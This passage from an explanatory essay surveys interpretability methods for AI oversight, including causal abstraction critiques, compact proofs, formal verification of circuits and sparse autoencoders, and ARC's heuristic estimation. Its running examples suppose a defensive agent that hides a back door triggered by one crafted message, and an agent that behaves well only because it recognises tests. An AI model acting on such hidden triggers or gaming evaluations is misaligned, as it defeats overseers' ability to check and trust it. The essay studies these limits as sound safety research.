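The definition of causal abstraction puts few limits on the map between the network and the account. Distributed alignment search uses rotations, but there is no rule that the translation has to be so simple. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, show what can happen without such a rule. They prove that any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves the task, under these further conditions:

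- There are at most countably many possible inputs, as is the case with text.
- Every layer keeps enough information to tell all inputs apart.
- From every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to fit in the algorithm's variables in the right order.

The adding network shows roughly why this works. Suppose it adds y and z first, and we want to match it to the account that starts with x + y. The activations in a layer determine x, y and z, so a sufficiently complicated map can compute x + y from them and put the result on one coordinate. We then replace that coordinate's value with 9, the value of x + y for (4, 5, 6), and translate back into ordinary activations to continue the run. The map can compute the expected answer, 12, from the 9 and the stored information about (1, 2, 3), and produce activations that make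 the network output 12. The account passes, although the network never computes x + y.

The map performs the arithmetic here, but we credit it to the account. Christiano's requirement that the procedure be "reasonable" was meant to rule this out.

The theorem only shows that such a map exists. Sutter and colleagues also trained maps to see whether gradient descent could find them. In one task, Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters had to finish a short story that introduces two people, Juana and Kristi, and ends with "Kristi gave it to". The right answer is Juana. In the proposed account, the network first computes the order of the names, then uses it to choose between them.

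With a complicated non-linear map, the account reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100% on randomly initialized models, which can't do the task. In the largest model, which began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, an eight-layer map was nearly perfect throughout training. The same account matched trained models too small to have learned the task, though less well. These results go beyond the theorem, which doesn't cover models that fail the task.

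The maps that people can actually train won't match every account to every network. One experiment tested an account in which a small network that compares pairs of vectors begins by copying its first input. Accuracy stayed near 50% even with a non-linear map, which could fit 1,000 training examples almost perfectly but not the full training set of over a million. It is hard to know beforehand which false accounts a trained map will match.

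### Thousands of accounts for one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) raise a different objection, asking whether the tests lead to a single account. They use networks small enough to check nearly every possibility. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR perfectly.

There are many ways to build XOR from simpler logical steps. For example, a network could check that at least one bit is 1 and that the two aren't both 1, or it could check whether only the first or only the second is 1. Méloux and colleagues took two such algorithms and searched for places where the network might carry out each one. Both had perfect interchange intervention accuracy, and there were 159 different ways to place them in the network.

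They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with *circuits*, parts of the network that produce the behaviour by themselves. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR without error. Together, these circuits had 45,543 consistent readings of what their neurons represent, an average of about 536 per circuit.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of accounts rose from 8 to 3,700 when the search started from algorithms, and from 38 to 910,000 when it started from circuits. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement of an algorithm, and none had exactly one reading of a circuit.

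These totals may overstate the conflict, because Méloux and colleagues count two accounts as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. A value can pass unchanged from one layer to the next, so both placements might be right. But the XOR network also matched two different algorithms, which imply different intermediate steps in its computation.

The networks were tiny and performed only one task, whereas a language model performs many. When the researchers trained a network on several logical tasks at once, the number of accounts fell, but the decline stopped being significant after four tasks. A larger network, trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Nobody can run the full search on a language model, but Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears at that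 scale has to show why.

This is worse than an inconclusive test for the dispute between Alice and Bob, because each could offer an account that passes perfectly, even though only one of the accounts includes a back door.

### Ways to narrow the choice

The simplest response to the theorem is to restrict the map, usually to rotations or other linear functions, so that it can do much less of the computation itself. In the experiment with names, linear maps approached a perfect score only for the fully trained model, and their accuracy during training roughly followed the model's. This looks like how a good test should behave. Sutter and colleagues share the intuition but say they can't justify it formally. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy on the task, so they may have learned part of the task themselves.

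Allowing only linear maps also assumes that networks store information linearly. An overseer who does this will miss any quantity that a network represents non-linearly, and Sutter and colleagues list several studies that found such representations. A linear test might therefore miss a dangerous plan even if nobody intended the model to hide it. The restriction does little to answer the second objection either, because Méloux and colleagues used only groups of individual neurons, without rotating anything, and still found thousands of accounts.

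Two papers make the limits on maps more exact. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) identifies which changes to a network's representation are guaranteed to preserve a match between an account and given blocks of activations. It assumes that the match exists, so it can help an overseer who already has the right account but not one who must choose between two accounts. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses linear maps of limited size to define when a simplified account represents a circuit, and notes that more than one valid map can exist between the same network and account.

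Another reply is to test the account on new inputs. The map in Sutter and colleagues' proof is an extreme case of memorising, and it isn't guaranteed to work on inputs it wasn't built for. Ordinary held-out examples aren't enough to expose this, because the trained maps did well on unseen sentences even in random networks. But when the test sentences also used new names, the maps could no longer match the account to the random network. In the trained network, the non-linear map was still perfect and the linear one did reasonably well. *Interpretability at Scale* tested its account of Alpaca with changed inputs and instructions and found the match robust.

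This is the most encouraging of the replies, because it distinguished a network that had learned the task from one that hadn't. The evidence comes from a single task, though, and it isn't clear that the same approach would distinguish two accounts of the same trained network. Researchers also have to choose which inputs count as new. If they hadn't thought to test sentences with new names, the random network would have kept its perfect score.

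One could also prefer the simplest account or the simplest map. Researchers who work with probes had the same debate years earlier, because a complicated probe can also learn the task by itself. They proposed several ways to trade accuracy against complexity, but Sutter and colleagues consider the debate unresolved. In Méloux and colleagues' experiments, simplicity didn't single out one account. They also doubt that anyone should dismiss an entirely different explanation because it needs one more node. They favour a stricter option, which requires an account to cover all of the network's states and to justify leaving any part out. This requirement is closer to the original theory of causal abstraction and to causal scrubbing.

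Finally, one can deny that there must be a single right account. Physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world in different terms and make identical predictions, and they use whichever is more convenient. Méloux and colleagues point to a dispute about distributed alignment search in which this view mattered. Critics had shown that a swap can change the output through a pathway that is normally dormant, so the resulting account misrepresents how the network usually works. Defenders replied, in part, that the account still predicts what the network will do and lets people control it.

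That may be enough for someone who wants to steer a model on familiar inputs, but an agent that defends a computer system is a harder case. Two accounts of the agent might agree on every swap tried with ordinary network traffic, but disagree about what it will do when it receives one carefully constructed message. The overseer can safely choose the more convenient account only if there is some reason to think the two agree on that message too, and a high average score on sampled traffic isn't such a reason.

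## Explanations that come with a proof

An agent that defends a computer system may receive a message unlike any in its tests. A proof about the agent's behaviour on a set of inputs covers such a message if the message is in that set.

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses proofs to judge explanations. Running a network on every input in a finite set proves how well it performs on that set, but this requires no understanding and takes far too long for any useful network. Someone who understands how the network works should be able to prove something about its performance with less computation. An explanation is therefore good to the degree that it shortens the proof or brings the proven performance closer to the true performance.

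Let M be the model, t an input from a known distribution, l the right answer, and f a score, for instance 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A proof establishes that

E[f(l, M(t))] ≥ b.

The number b is a lower bound on the model's average score. To find it, someone writes a program that computes b from the model's weights, and a mathematical argument that the program never returns more than the true average, whatever the weights. The argument is tiny compared with the weights, so the length of the full proof is roughly the number of steps the program takes. A program that always returns 0 never returns too high a number, but its bound is *vacuous*, meaning it gives no information about the model.

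A compact proof's bound on a model's performance holds even if the explanation behind it is false. The proof assumes the worst case for every part of the network left unexplained, so a false explanation can't make the model look better than it is. In causal scrubbing, by contrast, a false explanation can pass because its errors cancel on average. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that compact proofs can assess explanations from any source, measuring their accuracy by how tight the bound is and their simplicity by how short the proof is.

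### Picking the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. The models had a single layer, differed only in their random starting weights and training data, and averaged 99.92% accuracy. The task has about 16.8 million possible inputs, few enough to check them all for comparison.

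In a transformer, *attention* determines how much each item in the input contributes to the result. These models give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, then copy whatever received the most attention. Gross and colleagues turned different amounts of this explanation into 102 proof strategies, including these four:

| Strategy | Operations | Proven accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
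|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | about 140 trillion | 99.9% | about 1 billion |
| Run only lists with at most three different numbers | about 34 million | 95.3% | about 16,000 |
| Bound parts of the model separately, with a correction | about 2 million | 70.2% | about 8,000 |
| The same without the correction | about 2 million | 34.9% | about 8,000 |

The last column counts the values still needed to describe the model's behaviour fully if the proof's assumptions about the model's structure are right. Running every input assumes nothing about that structure, so this strategy needs a score for each of the 64 possible answers on each of the 16.8 million inputs.

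The second strategy is shorter because of how attention mixes numbers. If the model is right on lists like (50, 20, 20, 10) and (50, 30, 30, 10), it must also be right on (50, 20, 30, 10), so there is no need to run the model on that third list.

The correction in the third strategy shows how knowledge about a model can tighten a bound. Suppose two terms in a sum both depend on y, which lies between 0 and 10. The first term is y, and the second is −y, give or take 0.1. The sum is never below −0.1. But a proof that bounds the terms separately gives only −10.1, because it adds the lowest value of the first term, 0, to the lowest value of the second, −10.1, even though these occur at different values of y. If we know that the second term depends mostly on y, we can move its average, −y, into the first term before bounding the terms, and get −0.1. In the experiment, this kind of correction doubled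 the proven accuracy with almost no extra computation.

More faithful explanations also gave better bounds at the same length. Some strategies replace the model's attention pattern with a simpler one that depends only on how large each number is. Proven accuracy tended to be higher when a model's real pattern was closer to the simple one. For the group of strategies with the clearest trend, this closeness accounted for about 41% of the variation in proven accuracy between models.

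A proven accuracy of 95.3% leaves about 790,000 inputs without a guarantee, although the models get nearly all of them right. This gap doesn't matter much for comparing explanations, but it would matter to an overseer worried about a single harmful message.

### Small errors in the worst case

No trained network follows a simple explanation exactly, so a proof has to account for the difference. In these transformers, the attention pattern comes from multiplying four matrices. Gross and colleagues tried simplifying each matrix and bounding the errors. The errors and their combined effect were small, but the proof had to cover the worst possible combination, which was orders of magnitude larger. The resulting bound on accuracy was trivial.

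Suppose that 100 leftover terms of size 0.1 affect an answer, and the right answer leads by 5. If the terms have unrelated signs, they mostly cancel and typically add up to about 1, so the answer is safe. If they all have the same sign, they add up to 10 and the answer may be wrong. A proof has to cover the second case unless it can rule it out, and the obvious way to rule it out is to add up the terms for every input, which amounts to running the model on every input.

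Gross and colleagues speculate that there is often no short, understandable reason why such errors don't build up. They suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens.

The problem gets worse with depth. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) gives a general recipe for turning a *crosscoder* into a proof. A crosscoder is a network that describes the activations of many layers with a single list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The recipe removes the need to write a new proof by hand for every model. Let ε(n) be a bound on the crosscoder's error at layer n, and K(n) the most that layer n can magnify a difference. Then

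ε(n) ≤ K(n) · ε(n − 1) + the new error at layer n.

If each layer could double an error, an error of 0.01 could grow to more than 10 after ten layers, even if it shrinks in practice. The bounds were vacuous for a whole language model but gave some information about single blocks of neurons.

The new error comes partly from features that act on the same neuron. In ordinary crosscoders for a small story-writing model, the strongest feature supplied on average 30% of the total feature input to a neuron. Penalizing interactions during training raised this share to 80%, but also increased reconstruction error by 20%. Training can therefore make explanations easier to use in proofs, though *Interactions between crosscoder features* doesn't derive a useful bound for a full model.

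### Clock arithmetic and permutations

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies networks that add two numbers and start again from 0 after 58, so that 40 + 30 gives 11. Earlier researchers had found that such networks represent numbers as angles around a circle, but they had treated the central block of neurons as a black box and checked what it did by running every possible input.

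Yip and colleagues found that the block carries out numerical integration. Each neuron contributes something like the area of a narrow rectangle under a curve, and together the neurons approximate this integral over φ from −π to π:

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ · cos(k(a + b − c)).

Here a and b are the inputs, c is a candidate answer, and k is one of a few frequencies the network uses. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The right side is largest when c is the correct sum, so the network scores that answer highest.

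This explanation lets us bound the block's error without running every pair of inputs, using computation that grows only in proportion to the number of weights. For the four frequencies in one network, Yip and colleagues proved upper bounds on the integration error that ranged from 48% to 70% of the integral's typical size. A bound below 100% is informative, but the true errors were only 3% to 5%. The rectangles overlap in some places and leave gaps in others, and these errors partly cancel. The researchers didn't know how to prove this cancellation with little computation.

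In another experiment, proofs helped to distinguish between competing explanations. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, trained 100 networks to combine permutations of five objects. There are 120 permutations, and the network has to output the result of doing one after another. Two earlier teams had explained such networks differently. Wu and colleagues proposed a more complete explanation, in which the network represents a permutation by how it shuffles a small, symmetrical set of points. Their proof has four steps:

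1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Find a lower bound on how far the right answer leads in the idealised network.
3. Find an upper bound on how much the real network's lead could differ.
4. Count the pairs of permutations for which the lead is larger than the possible difference.

The idealised network is so symmetrical that running it on one pair is enough to complete the second step for all 14,400. The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 for running every pair. It guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the networks, but gave a bound of 0 for roughly half. The researchers found that many of the networks where the proof failed departed from the explanation. Among the 55 networks without such a departure, the guaranteed accuracy averaged 91.7%.

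Wu and colleagues also built a proof from one of the earlier explanations, which says that each neuron responds identically to certain groups of permutations. The proof gave a bound of 0 for every network. The team that proposed this explanation had tested it by intervening on the network's internal states, and the results didn't contradict it. But Wu and colleagues got similar results on a network for which the explanation couldn't be true. The proof was therefore a more demanding test than the interventions.

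A failed proof doesn't refute an explanation, because whoever turns the explanation into a program may allow for worse cases than necessary. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they may have done this with the earlier explanation, which contained real observations about the networks.

### Circuits that match the network everywhere in a region

To check whether a circuit produces a behaviour by itself, researchers usually test it on a sample of inputs. The sample leaves out most of the inputs the network could receive. If each pixel in a picture can vary even slightly in brightness, the number of possible pictures is practically endless.

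Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a *neural network verifier* to cover such ranges. This program takes a network, a region of inputs and a forbidden type of output, and tries to prove that no input in the region leads to that output. Many verifiers pass the whole region through the network one layer at a time, enclosing the results in a simple shape that may be larger than necessary. For example, if x lies between 0 and 1, then x − x is always 0, but a verifier that tracks only ranges will give a range of −1 to 1. A proof from such a verifier can be trusted, but the property may still be true if the verifier doesn't find a proof.

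To check a circuit, Hadad and colleagues place a copy of it beside the full network and ask the verifier to bound the difference between their outputs. Write N(z) for the network's output on input z, and C(z, α) for the circuit's output when the rest of the network has activations α. They define two guarantees, each with a tolerance δ:

- *Input robustness* fixes α, for instance at zero, and requires ‖C(z, α) − N(z)‖ ≤ δ for every input z in a continuous region Z.
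- *Patching robustness* takes a set of reference inputs x and requires ‖C(x, α) − N(x)‖ ≤ δ for every α that the rest of the network could have on some input in Z.

The second guarantee requires the circuit to work with any values that the rest of the network takes on inputs in the region. This addresses an old disagreement about whether to replace those values with zeros, averages or values from other inputs.

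Hadad and colleagues tried this on small image-recognition networks. Of the circuits they found by testing samples, only 9.5% to 46.5% were input-robust, depending on the dataset. When zeros or averages replaced the rest of the network, 33% to 63% were patching-robust. A search that keeps only circuits with a proof raised both figures to 100%, usually with circuits of similar size. On one set of small photographs, the average input-robust circuit had about 19 components instead of 16. The search took about 50 minutes per circuit, compared with a quarter of a second for sampling. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verifiers can't handle state-of-the-art models.

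### Four meanings of "minimal"

Researchers generally prefer small circuits because they are easier to understand. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four senses in which a circuit can be as small as possible, using a toy network with two input bits, x1 and x2. It has six components:

- v1 = x2
- v2 = x1
- v3 = x1
- v4 = x1 XOR x2
- v5 = x1 XOR x2
- v6 = x2 XOR x2, which is always 0

The output is the XOR of all six. The XOR of a value with itself is 0, so v2 cancels v3, v4 cancels v5, and the network outputs x2. A circuit is faithful here if the XOR of its own components is x2 for all four possible inputs.

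| Kind of minimality | Requirement for a faithful circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some one component breaks it | {v1, v2, v3, v4, v5} |
| Locally minimal | Removing any one component breaks it | {v1, v2, v3} |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any set of components breaks it | {v2, v4} |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | {v1} |

The circuit {v1, v2, v3} is only locally minimal, because removing v2 and v3 together leaves v1, which is faithful by itself. The circuit {v2, v4} needs both of its components to compute x1 XOR (x1 XOR x2), which equals x2.

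So {v1} and {v2, v4} both compute the network's output perfectly, and neither contains anything unnecessary, yet they have no component in common. The first reads x2 directly, while the second combines x2 with x1 and then removes x1. A proof that a circuit is faithful and subset-minimal therefore doesn't show that it is the only explanation. Choosing the smallest circuit would single out {v1} here, but not in a network with two more copies of v1, which would still output x2 and would have three circuits of that size.

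Suppose we keep one of the two circuits and give all the other components the values they have on a single other input. Both circuits pass this test, because those values always cancel. In a stricter test, such as causal scrubbing, the replacement values can come from several different inputs, so they don't have to cancel, and both circuits fail. The smallest circuit that passes the stricter test is {v1, v2, v3, v4, v5}. It is unique, but it isn't much of a simplification because it includes everything that ever varies.

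The choice of test also affects how easy it is to find a minimal circuit. The simplest search removes components one at a time and keeps each removal that leaves the circuit faithful. It always ends with a subset-minimal circuit if adding components to a faithful circuit never breaks it. The toy network doesn't meet this condition, since {v1} is faithful and {v1, v2} isn't. Hadad and colleagues prove that the condition holds if the test requires both kinds of robustness, the region for patching includes the region for inputs, and any mixture of permitted activations is also permitted.

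Other formal work explains a single decision in terms of the input. A *sufficient reason* is a set of input features that fixes the output whatever the other features are. If f is the network and S a set of features of the input x, then S is a sufficient reason when

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ that agrees with x on S.

In the toy network with x1 = 0 and x2 = 1, the set {x2} is a sufficient reason for the output 1, because changing x1 doesn't change the output. This is true whichever circuit we prefer, since the definition doesn't depend on how the network computes its output. An output can also have more than one sufficient reason. If a network outputs 1 when at least one of its two input bits is 1, and both bits are 1, then each bit is a sufficient reason by itself.

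For the agent that defends a computer system, a sufficient reason might be a short string in the incoming traffic that makes the agent open a port regardless of the other traffic. An overseer would learn what triggered the command and could look for the same string elsewhere. But the overseer wouldn't learn what the agent had inferred from the string, or whether it had recognised a request from an attacker.

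### Guarantees for parts of a language model

Researchers have recently applied formal verification to single components of language models. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied two attention heads, the parallel units that carry out attention, in the first layer of GPT-2, an early language model. An earlier study had labelled both heads as detectors of repeated words. For each of 60 sentences, Zhang and colleagues tried to prove that the word each head attends to most stays the same under any tiny change to the numbers that represent the words. They succeeded for all 60 sentences with one head but for only one sentence with the other.

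Two components with the same label can therefore differ a lot in how reliably they fit it. There were signs of this even without the proofs. On unchanged inputs, the second head attended most to the repeated word in only 36 of the 60 sentences. The permitted changes were also much smaller than replacing one word with its nearest neighbour, so the guarantee doesn't cover any actual change of wording. For deeper layers, Zhang and colleagues don't give a full proof, because they rely partly on an error estimate from samples, with a safety margin.

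In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) address a more common way of explaining language models. The neurons in these models usually respond to many unrelated things, so researchers train a second, more readable network to stand in for part of the model. A *sparse autoencoder* reconstructs a layer's activations from a few active features, and a *transcoder* imitates what a block of neurons computes. Each feature gets a label in ordinary language. These labels describe the second network, so they are useful to an overseer only if that network matches the part of the model it replaces.

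Let B(h) be what the model's block computes from activations h, and T(h) what the transcoder computes. Ladner and Althoff call the transcoder *δ-equivalent* to the block over a region H if

‖B(h) − T(h)‖∞ ≤ δ for every h in H.

The subscript ∞ means that we take the largest difference across the output coordinates. For a sparse autoencoder, we compare the activations with their reconstruction. The region H contains the model's activations on paraphrases of a sentence and points between them. A verifier gives an upper bound on the worst difference, and a search for bad cases gives a lower bound.

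For the autoencoder on layer 1 of GPT-2, the certified difference was typically below 1, which is no smaller than some of the changes that paraphrasing causes in GPT-2's own activations. For layer 1 of Llama 3.2 1B, a newer model, the median limits were 0.055 and 0.225 for the smallest paraphrases, and 0.187 and 1.935 for the largest. In both models the gap was wider in later layers. The lower limits rose too, so the verifier's conservative estimates aren't the only cause.

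Ladner and Althoff then retrained the autoencoder for layer 6 of GPT-2, adding a penalty for the size of the region of possible errors. The certified gap shrank by about 90%, but its median was still about 50, and for a quarter of the test sentences it was above 800. The average number of active features on an ordinary sentence also fell from 74 to 14, which should make the autoencoder easier to read, though it reconstructed ordinary sentences slightly less well.

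The features were less stable than the smaller gap might suggest. Only two or three of the 20 strongest features were certain to stay among the top 20 throughout the region. In tests on five families of models, paraphrasing a sentence could change many of its strongest features. For the largest paraphrases, the average overlap corresponded to keeping roughly 5 to 14 of the top 20, depending on the model and the stand-in. An overseer could therefore get quite different explanations for two sentences with the same meaning. Some of this instability comes from the models. GPT-2 changed its next-word prediction for 21% of even the smallest paraphrases, and a faithful stand-in should reflect that.

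Each of these guarantees covers only one layer. Ladner and Althoff draw a region around the activations they observe at a layer and verify the stand-in there, but they don't prove that the earlier layers keep the activations inside that region. To connect the layers, they would have to show that everything one layer can produce falls within the region they verified for the next. For layer 6 of GPT-2, they report that the region is about five times too small.

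### When AI writes the proofs

Until recently, the amount of expert work needed was a serious obstacle to proving properties of software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its model Claude has proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that certain test programs built from these libraries will exit normally on any input under 64 MB, within a formal model of the computer. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). Jason Gross and Rajashree Agrawal, who worked on compact proofs, are among the project's authors.

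This skill should help with neural networks too. People had to write the early compact proofs by hand for each model and task, whereas AI systems could try many more explanations and ways of turning each one into a proof. Length also matters less if a computer checks the proof. An overseer who only wants a guarantee can accept a proof of 180 million lines, even if nobody learns anything from reading it.

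But software usually avoids crashing for a reason. For example, a loop may stop at the end of a list because a programmer added a line that compares the position with the list's length. A proof can use that check to cover every list at once. "The program doesn't crash" is also easy to state formally, whereas nobody has formally defined "harmful command" in a way that covers everything an overseer cares about.

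A network's good behaviour may have no such reason behind it. The network may behave well simply because nothing in it makes thousands of small errors line up. The absence of a pattern is hard to prove. Suppose someone flips a coin a million times, records the results and wants to prove that fewer than 51% are heads. Without some pattern to rely on, even the best mathematician, human or AI, would have to check more than 490,000 tails.

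Before counting a million coin flips, we would confidently expect about half to be heads. Counting them is easy, but the equivalent for a network is running it on every possible input, and a language model has far too many. A *heuristic explanation* formalises the kind of expectation we had about the coins, so that someone can estimate a network's behaviour without proving that no hidden pattern exists.

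## Explanations that assume no structure unless it is shown

If we flip a coin a million times, we expect about half the flips to be heads because we assume that heads and tails are equally likely and that the flips don't affect one another. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), Christiano, Neyman and Xu of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposed reasoning about computations in the same way. We treat two quantities as independent unless we know of a connection between them, and estimate on that basis. If someone later finds a connection, we revise the estimate.

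The Alignment Research Center's 2024 post *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* contrasts heuristic explanations with proofs. Suppose one neuron in an image network detects curves and feeds strongly into a later neuron, and we want to explain why the later neuron also responds to curves. A proof would have to rule out a third neuron that cancels the first one's effect, whereas a heuristic explanation assumes there is no such neuron until somebody finds one.

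The same assumption lets us treat the small errors that spoil compact proofs as having unrelated signs, so we can expect the errors mostly to cancel. Gabriel Wu, then visiting ARC, wrote a heuristic explanation of the small transformer that picks the largest of several numbers, and his estimates were much closer to its true accuracy than the proven lower bounds were.

A heuristic estimate carries no guarantee. Unlike a correct proof, it may have to change when someone discovers new structure, so an overseer can trust it only as far as somebody has looked thoroughly for such structure.

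### Even and odd numbers of prime factors

Michael Winer gives a mathematical example in the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026). Let λ(i) be +1 if i has an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and −1 if it has an odd number. For instance, 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three, so λ(12) = −1. We want the average of λ over all numbers up to 2³⁰, which is about a billion.

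Nothing obvious favours even or odd, so the default estimate is 0. Suppose we factor 1,000 of the numbers, chosen at random, and their values of λ add up to 40. Someone who relies on sampling would divide 40 by 1,000 and estimate the average at 0.04. Winer treats the values as independent, so the 1,000 known values give no information about the others, which still contribute 0. He divides 40 by 2³⁰ and gets about 0.00000004. If λ behaves like a series of coin flips, the true average is typically around 0.00003 from zero, so Winer's estimate is far better.

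Both assumptions behind that estimate could have been false. Winer notes that mathematicians had already proved that λ averages out to zero in the long run, but not that its values are independent, which he says would follow from the Riemann hypothesis. Williams reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, has since proved the hypothesis with the AI model Claude. The hypothesis is equivalent to the statement that the sum of λ up to N grows hardly faster than the square root of N, which is how a sum of coin flips grows. This supports Winer's estimate, but because the statement is only about the sum, it doesn't rule out every correlation between values at particular numbers.

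ARC claims that whenever such an assumption fails, there is an explanation of the failure that would correct the estimate.

### Counting the surprise that remains

ARC's 2024 post also proposes a way to measure how good an explanation is, called *surprise accounting*. An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits. A coin that lands heads is 1 bit of surprise, and a one-in-a-thousand event is about 10. The total for an explanation is

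total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation.

The first term counts how many times something in the explanation worked out for no apparent reason. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour still is given the explanation. They correspond roughly to the length of a compact proof and the looseness of its bound, but both terms are in bits, so we can add them.

The post's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs, each TRUE or FALSE. Its two halves take the same eight inputs. In each half, four gates combine the inputs in pairs, two gates combine those results, and one gate combines the last two. A final gate combines the outputs of the two halves. The circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 possible inputs, and we want to know why.

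Without an explanation, TRUE and FALSE are equally likely for each input, so the surprise is 256 bits. We can then notice three things about the circuit, one after another:

1. The final gate is an OR, which outputs TRUE in three cases out of four. Noticing that it isn't an AND costs 1 bit.
2. The NOT gates follow a pattern. At each of the eight inputs, exactly one half has a NOT. At the seven later places, either both halves have one or neither does. This costs 15 bits. Corresponding values in the two halves therefore start out as opposites, with a correlation of −1. If we treat the other gates as random, each layer halves the correlation, and it is −0.125 at the final gate. The chance that both halves are FALSE is then (1 − 0.125)/4, or about 22%.
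3. Wherever the top half has an AND, the bottom half has an OR, and the other way round. This costs 7 bits. By De Morgan's laws, "not (A and B)" is the same as "(not A) or (not B)", so the bottom half always outputs the opposite of the top half. One of them is always TRUE.

| What the explanation includes | Bits in the explanation | Chance of TRUE for each input | Bits left in the behaviour | Total |
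|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 50% | 256 | 256 |
| The final OR | 1 | 75% | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The final OR and the NOT gates | 16 | 78.125% | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| All three patterns | 23 | 100% | 0 | 23 |

The pattern of NOT gates hardly helps by itself, because it takes 15 bits to specify and removes just over 15. It becomes useful only once we also notice the pattern of ANDs and ORs.

ARC compares the total with the amount of selection that went into producing the behaviour. If the two are equal, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. This circuit consists of a randomly chosen top half and a negated copy of it, joined with an OR, so any further pattern could only have arisen by accident.

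The full explanation of this circuit is also a proof, but the best explanation of a circuit needn't be. If a circuit computed a cryptographic hash function, we would not expect to do better than treating its output as random. Under surprise accounting, a table of facts is a good enough explanation of a network that has memorised them, if no other explanation has a lower total surprise.

The totals depend on judgement. Counting 1 bit for the final OR assumes that an AND would have been equally likely. That assumption is reasonable for a randomly assembled circuit, but much less clearly so for the billions of weights in a language model.

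### What makes an estimate mechanistic

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) now usually calls these estimates *mechanistic*. Mechanistic estimation means deducing what a computation will do from its structure, whereas sampling means running it on some inputs and assuming that the rest are similar. ARC's post *Competing with sampling* acknowledges that ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but one case in the post shows how strictly ARC uses the word.

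A network takes n bits as input and outputs a number. A simple heuristic argument puts its average output at 0, and we know nothing else about its structure. We run it on 100 inputs and get 1 every time. Sampling estimates the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator has to return 100/2ⁿ, because it uses 1 for the 100 inputs we checked and has no structural reason to change the default of 0 for the others. If n is 100, this estimate is about 8 × 10⁻²⁹.

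This looks perverse, and the mechanistic estimate is badly wrong if the network really does output 1 every time. ARC answers that there must then be a short explanation of why it does, and that the estimator should return 1 once it has that explanation. The 100 results are evidence that some reason exists, but they don't show what it is.

The reason for an agent's good behaviour can matter more to an overseer than its test results. Suppose an agent behaves well in 100 tests because it recognises them as tests. An estimate based on those samples would be reassuring but may be wrong for real use. An accurate explanation of the good behaviour would have to mention that the agent recognises tests.

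Winer applies the rule to every part of a network as well as to the whole. If two neurons were correlated on 100 samples, a mechanistic estimator may not assume that they are correlated in general. Deriving some complicated object from the network and sampling that instead also breaks the rule.

He also describes the aim as breaking a dangerous object into pieces that can't conspire. A single neuron is too simple to be deceptive, but analysing neurons one at a time would miss deception that arises from how they work together. The pieces therefore have to be simple and, as far as anyone can tell, uncorrelated.

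An estimator can still use randomness. In the example with prime factors, it could choose 1,000 numbers at random, but it could not divide by 1,000, because that assumes the unchecked numbers resemble the checked ones.

### Doing at least as well as sampling

Sampling is hard to beat because a large random sample is very likely to be representative. ARC's *matching sampling principle* is the conjecture that, given a suitable explanation, a mechanistic estimator can always do at least as well as sampling in the same computing time.

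*Competing with sampling* begins with a simple version that turns out to be flawed. Write M for a type of network, θ for its weights, and M_θ(x) for its output on an n-bit input x. For every M there should be an estimator G, and for every θ an explanation π no longer than some constant multiple of θ, such that for every tolerance ε > 0:

1. G runs in time O(Time(M_θ)/ε²), where Time(M_θ) is the time needed to run the network once.
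2. (G(θ, π, ε) − E[M_θ(x)])² ≤ ε² · Var[M_θ(x)].
3. G is mechanistic.

The first two conditions come from sampling. Running the network on 1/ε² random inputs takes the time in condition 1, up to a constant factor, and gives the expected squared error on the right-hand side of condition 2. If ε is 0.01, that means 10,000 runs and a typical error of 1% of the output's standard deviation.

A circuit with 100 input bits that outputs 0 or 1 illustrates why the principle might be true. Suppose the default estimate of its average output is 0.5, but the true average is 0.49. About 10,000 samples would be enough to notice the difference. A mechanistic estimator needs an explanation for the difference, and ARC considers two possible explanations.

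- Different gates may reuse the same inputs, which makes their outputs correlated. The explanation can then describe this, and the estimator can correct its estimate without running the circuit at all.
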